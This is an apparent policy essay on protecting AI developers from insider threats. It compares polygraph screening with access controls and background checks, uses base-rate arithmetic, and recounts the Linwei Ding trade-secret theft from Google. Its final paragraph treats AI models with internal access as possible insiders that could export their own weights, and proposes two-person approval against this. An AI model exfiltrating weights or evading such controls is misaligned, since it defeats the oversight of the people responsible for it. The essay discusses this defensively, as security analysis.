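Public proposals for protecting AI developers from insiders concentrate on access and monitoring. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotage and tampering with AI models, recommends strong access controls, logs that nobody can alter, insider threat programmes and audits of training data for poisoned content. The audits help against an insider who wants to corrupt a model, because they can find the damage without first identifying who did it.

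A retired FBI agent gave similar advice in *Control & Computer Security* (Kelly, 2025), an interview at an event on controlling AI systems. He recommended thorough vetting before hiring, continued monitoring and a plan for responding to incidents. He warned that testing people for weaknesses, as engineers do by attacking their own systems, raises problems of entrapment and constitutional rights.

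*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the leading companies at about level 3 on a five-level security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not a capable foreign state. The essay recommends that companies better protect the models they use internally, which may lack the safeguards of public versions. It also recommends that they survey their staff before tightening security and design controls that people can work under. It does not mention polygraphs. Pistillo and colleagues also omit them from their list of measures the US government uses against human insiders, although several agencies rely on them.

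Someone may still have proposed polygraph tests for AI staff. Companies seldom publish their personnel security plans in detail, and officials could have raised the idea privately. Anyone who proposes such tests should explain what they would add to these other measures.

Even specialists in vetting people are cautious about what their methods achieve. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe the risks from human insiders as hard to understand and manage despite decades of effort.

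### Two insiders among 2,000 staff

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 people with sensitive access, two of whom are insiders who plan to steal or sabotage its models. This is the same base rate as in the example of 10,000 laboratory employees. The smaller group in the table is 200 people, including one insider, who can reach the model weights, the files of numbers that store what a model learned in training. The error rates are the same as in the laboratory example, with an accuracy index (A) of 0.90.

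| Group tested | Share of insiders caught | Insiders who fail, on average | Innocent staff who fail | Chance that a person who fails is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff, two insiders | 80% | 1.6 | 320 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 staff, two insiders | 50% | 1.0 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 2,000 staff, two insiders | 20% | 0.4 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 200 staff, one insider | 80% | 0.8 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 200 staff, one insider | 50% | 0.5 | 7 | 6.9% |
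| 200 staff, one insider | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |

Setting the threshold to catch most insiders would also put 320 innocent people under suspicion, about one in six of the company's sensitive staff. If each follow-up took an investigator two weeks, the work would occupy about 13 investigators for a year. If the company instead set the threshold so that only eight innocent people failed, the chance that both insiders passed would be 64 percent, assuming their results were independent.

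The results for the smaller group look better mainly because the example assumes that it includes an insider. If insiders are as rare in this group as in the larger one, at one in 1,000, there is an 82 percent chance that the 200 people include none. The strict threshold would still flag about 32 people, and most likely all of them would be innocent.

A polygraph test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.86, the median in laboratory studies, would flag about 490 innocent people in the larger group and 49 in the smaller one if it were set to catch 80 percent of insiders.

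### How an AI company differs from a weapons laboratory

A company would find it harder to investigate the people it flagged than the Energy Department did. Investigators confirmed their suspicions of Aldrich Ames through his bank records, which an employer has no general power to demand. The company could search its own systems, but it could do that without a polygraph.

Most of the weapons scientists already held security clearances when the tests began. The US government ordinarily gives clearances only to citizens, and only after a background investigation. Many AI researchers have never held one. A supporter of testing could argue that malicious insiders may therefore be more common at AI companies, which would make a failed test somewhat more informative. But this is a better argument for ordinary background checks, because a company can verify what they find.

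AI companies also recruit from all over the world. Questions about foreign contacts make some sense for a scientist who has agreed to report such contacts under government rules, but much less for an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai and who may react to the question simply because she expects others to suspect her. If federal examiners gave the test, she might also fear for her visa.

Screening questions would also be vaguer at an AI company. Weapons laboratories mark documents as classified and train staff in what the markings mean. At an AI company, nobody labels a researcher's new ideas as secret, and researchers who change companies remember much of what they learned. So two honest people might disagree about whether a conversation at a conference disclosed a trade secret.

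An AI researcher who objects to the polygraph can join a direct competitor, whereas a weapons designer had few other places in the United States to design warheads. A contributor to the online discussion *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* warns that staff may threaten to leave for a competitor if security makes their work harder or they think it is only for show. Polygraph screening could therefore cause a company to lose secrets, because a researcher who leaves takes years of knowledge to a rival.

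An AI developer has the advantage that much of what it most needs to protect is on computers it controls. It can keep model weights on a few servers, record every attempt to copy them and require two people to approve any export. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already limits how much data can leave its network and which programs can run. A weapons laboratory can apply such controls to computer files, but not to paper or to what people remember.

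AI companies have the same difficulty protecting information that employees remember. A training trick that took a year to discover may fit in one sentence, and no log will record an employee repeating it over dinner. A polygraph examiner could in principle ask about this, but it would be the kind of vague question that examiners handle worst.

Polygraph screening would also not have prevented some recent security failures at AI companies. According to the same essay, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to an outside contractor. Testing Anthropic's own employees would not have covered those users. The company had separately exposed information about the model through a misconfigured website system, and polygraphs do not prevent configuration mistakes.

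### How Google caught Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. His case shows that an AI company can have records of a theft for a year without noticing it. The details come mostly from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), so some remain allegations.

Google had many of the controls that security researchers recommend. It restricted sensitive information to employees who needed it, logged file transfers, limited network access from China and scanned for suspicious activity. One alarm was meant to go off if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

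Ding worked on the software that makes graphics chips run efficiently, and his job gave him permission to see the files. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 of them to his personal account. He copied the contents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, had offered him the job of chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

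Google noticed an upload in December 2023, while Ding was in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

Google suspended Ding's access and searched his full network history only after it learned, around 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. The search revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. Prosecutors did not say whether the location alarm had gone off. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

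By 8 December, the evidence of Ding's early uploads had been in Google's logs for more than seven months. A polygraph examiner might have caught him lying that day, and the law would probably have allowed Google to ask for a test, since it had a specific loss and a suspect with access. But a search of his earlier transfers would have shown that same day whether he was lying, without depending on how nervous he was. Wen Ho Lee's investigators missed the same chance when they didn't search his computer files.

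In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

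On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

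The judge's ruling matters for anyone who would copy the Energy Department's questions. If Ding thought he was building a business, he could have felt little unease answering "no" to a question about espionage for a foreign government. A company worried about people like him would have to ask whether they had copied files or taken a second job, which it can often check in its own records. The light sentence also weakens deterrence, because an engineer who steals for a start-up has much less to lose than a spy who faces life in prison.

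### Testing a very small group

The best argument for screening applies to perhaps 20 people who could copy the weights of a very dangerous model or switch off the systems that protect them. Nobody can undo a theft of weights, so even a small chance of preventing one may be worth a lot. McSlarrow used similar reasoning in 2003 when he limited the Energy Department's proposed mandatory tests to the people with the most valuable information.

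If 20 people were tested at the threshold that catches 80 percent of insiders, about three innocent people would fail, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. If one person in 1,000 is an insider, the chance that the group includes one is about 2 percent, so the test would have about a 1.6 percent chance of flagging a real insider. It might also deter an insider who believed it worked. The government would have to give the test under one of the contractor exemptions.

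However, three innocent failures in a team of 20 could badly disrupt the work, and colleagues would quickly guess who had failed. A lenient threshold would probably flag nobody, but it would miss four insiders in five, and managers might then trust the whole group too much. Better protection is also practical for a team this small. A company can require any two of the 20 to approve each export and have a third person review the logs. These measures apply every day, whereas a polygraph test gives one uncertain result every few years.

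If officials and a company still wanted to test such a group, they should fix the threshold in advance, pay people in full while a case is open, and set a deadline for deciding it.

### Testing after a specific loss

A failed polygraph is more likely to identify a thief when the test follows a theft, because the theft is known to have happened and the suspects are few. Suppose the company has grounds to suspect five people of copying model weights, and exactly one is guilty. With an A of 0.86 and a threshold that catches 80 percent of thieves, about 25 percent of innocent people fail. On average, 0.8 guilty people and one innocent person would fail, so a person who failed would have about a 45 percent chance of being the thief, nearly 100 times the figure for screening 2,000 staff.

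The examiner may also be able to use a concealed information test. If investigators know the name of the outside account that received the files, the examiner can put it among four invented names. The test works only if the company keeps the name secret, including in the written description of the incident that the law requires it to give the suspect. Details that every authorised user knows, such as the folder's name, would be useless.

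These results could help investigators decide whose devices to examine first. They would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone, because more than half of the people who failed would be innocent. The federal Act might still allow a dismissal, since the suspicion that justified the test can serve as the extra evidence it requires, so a company should set a higher standard than the Act does. It should also keep investigating the people who pass, because each would still have about a 6 percent chance of being the thief.

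### Background and reliability checks

Background checks are a better use of an AI company's money than polygraph tests, because the company can confirm degrees, past jobs and criminal records before it gives someone sensitive access. The checks need to be repeated after hiring, though. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began uploading files three years later, so even a perfect check at hiring would not have detected the theft.

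A review of outside jobs and business interests would have been more useful in Ding's case. He pitched his company to investors in Beijing under his own name. Google could have asked staff with sensitive access each year to declare any outside companies, and compared their answers with business registers and public announcements. Some people would lie, but an employer can prove that a declaration is false if the company is registered.

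The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program offers a model for the few people with the most dangerous access. A company could copy its procedures for redesigning jobs first, removing people temporarily and letting them return after treatment. The programme's alcohol tests are less relevant, because a colleague can usually review a tired or drunk engineer's change to a computer system before it takes effect, whereas a guard's mistake with a weapon can do harm immediately.

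The main objection is that debts, depression and foreign relatives predict little about who will steal, and US law limits what a company can ask about them. An employer may generally require medical examinations of current staff only if they are job-related and necessary for the business, and it may not treat people worse because of their national origin. A wide programme would also be open to abuse. The Pentagon used polygraph tests to find people who talked to journalists, and a company could similarly use personal monitoring against employees who raise safety concerns with reporters or regulators. Staff would have reason to fear this unless an independent person controlled the files and the rules forbade using them for this purpose.

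Controls on what people can do avoid most of these objections because they apply to everybody with the same access, regardless of birthplace or debts. They can also cover AI models with access to internal systems, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts as possible insiders. A polygraph cannot test a model, and a background check reveals little about one. Requiring two people to approve any export of weights would stop either an engineer or a model from exporting them alone.
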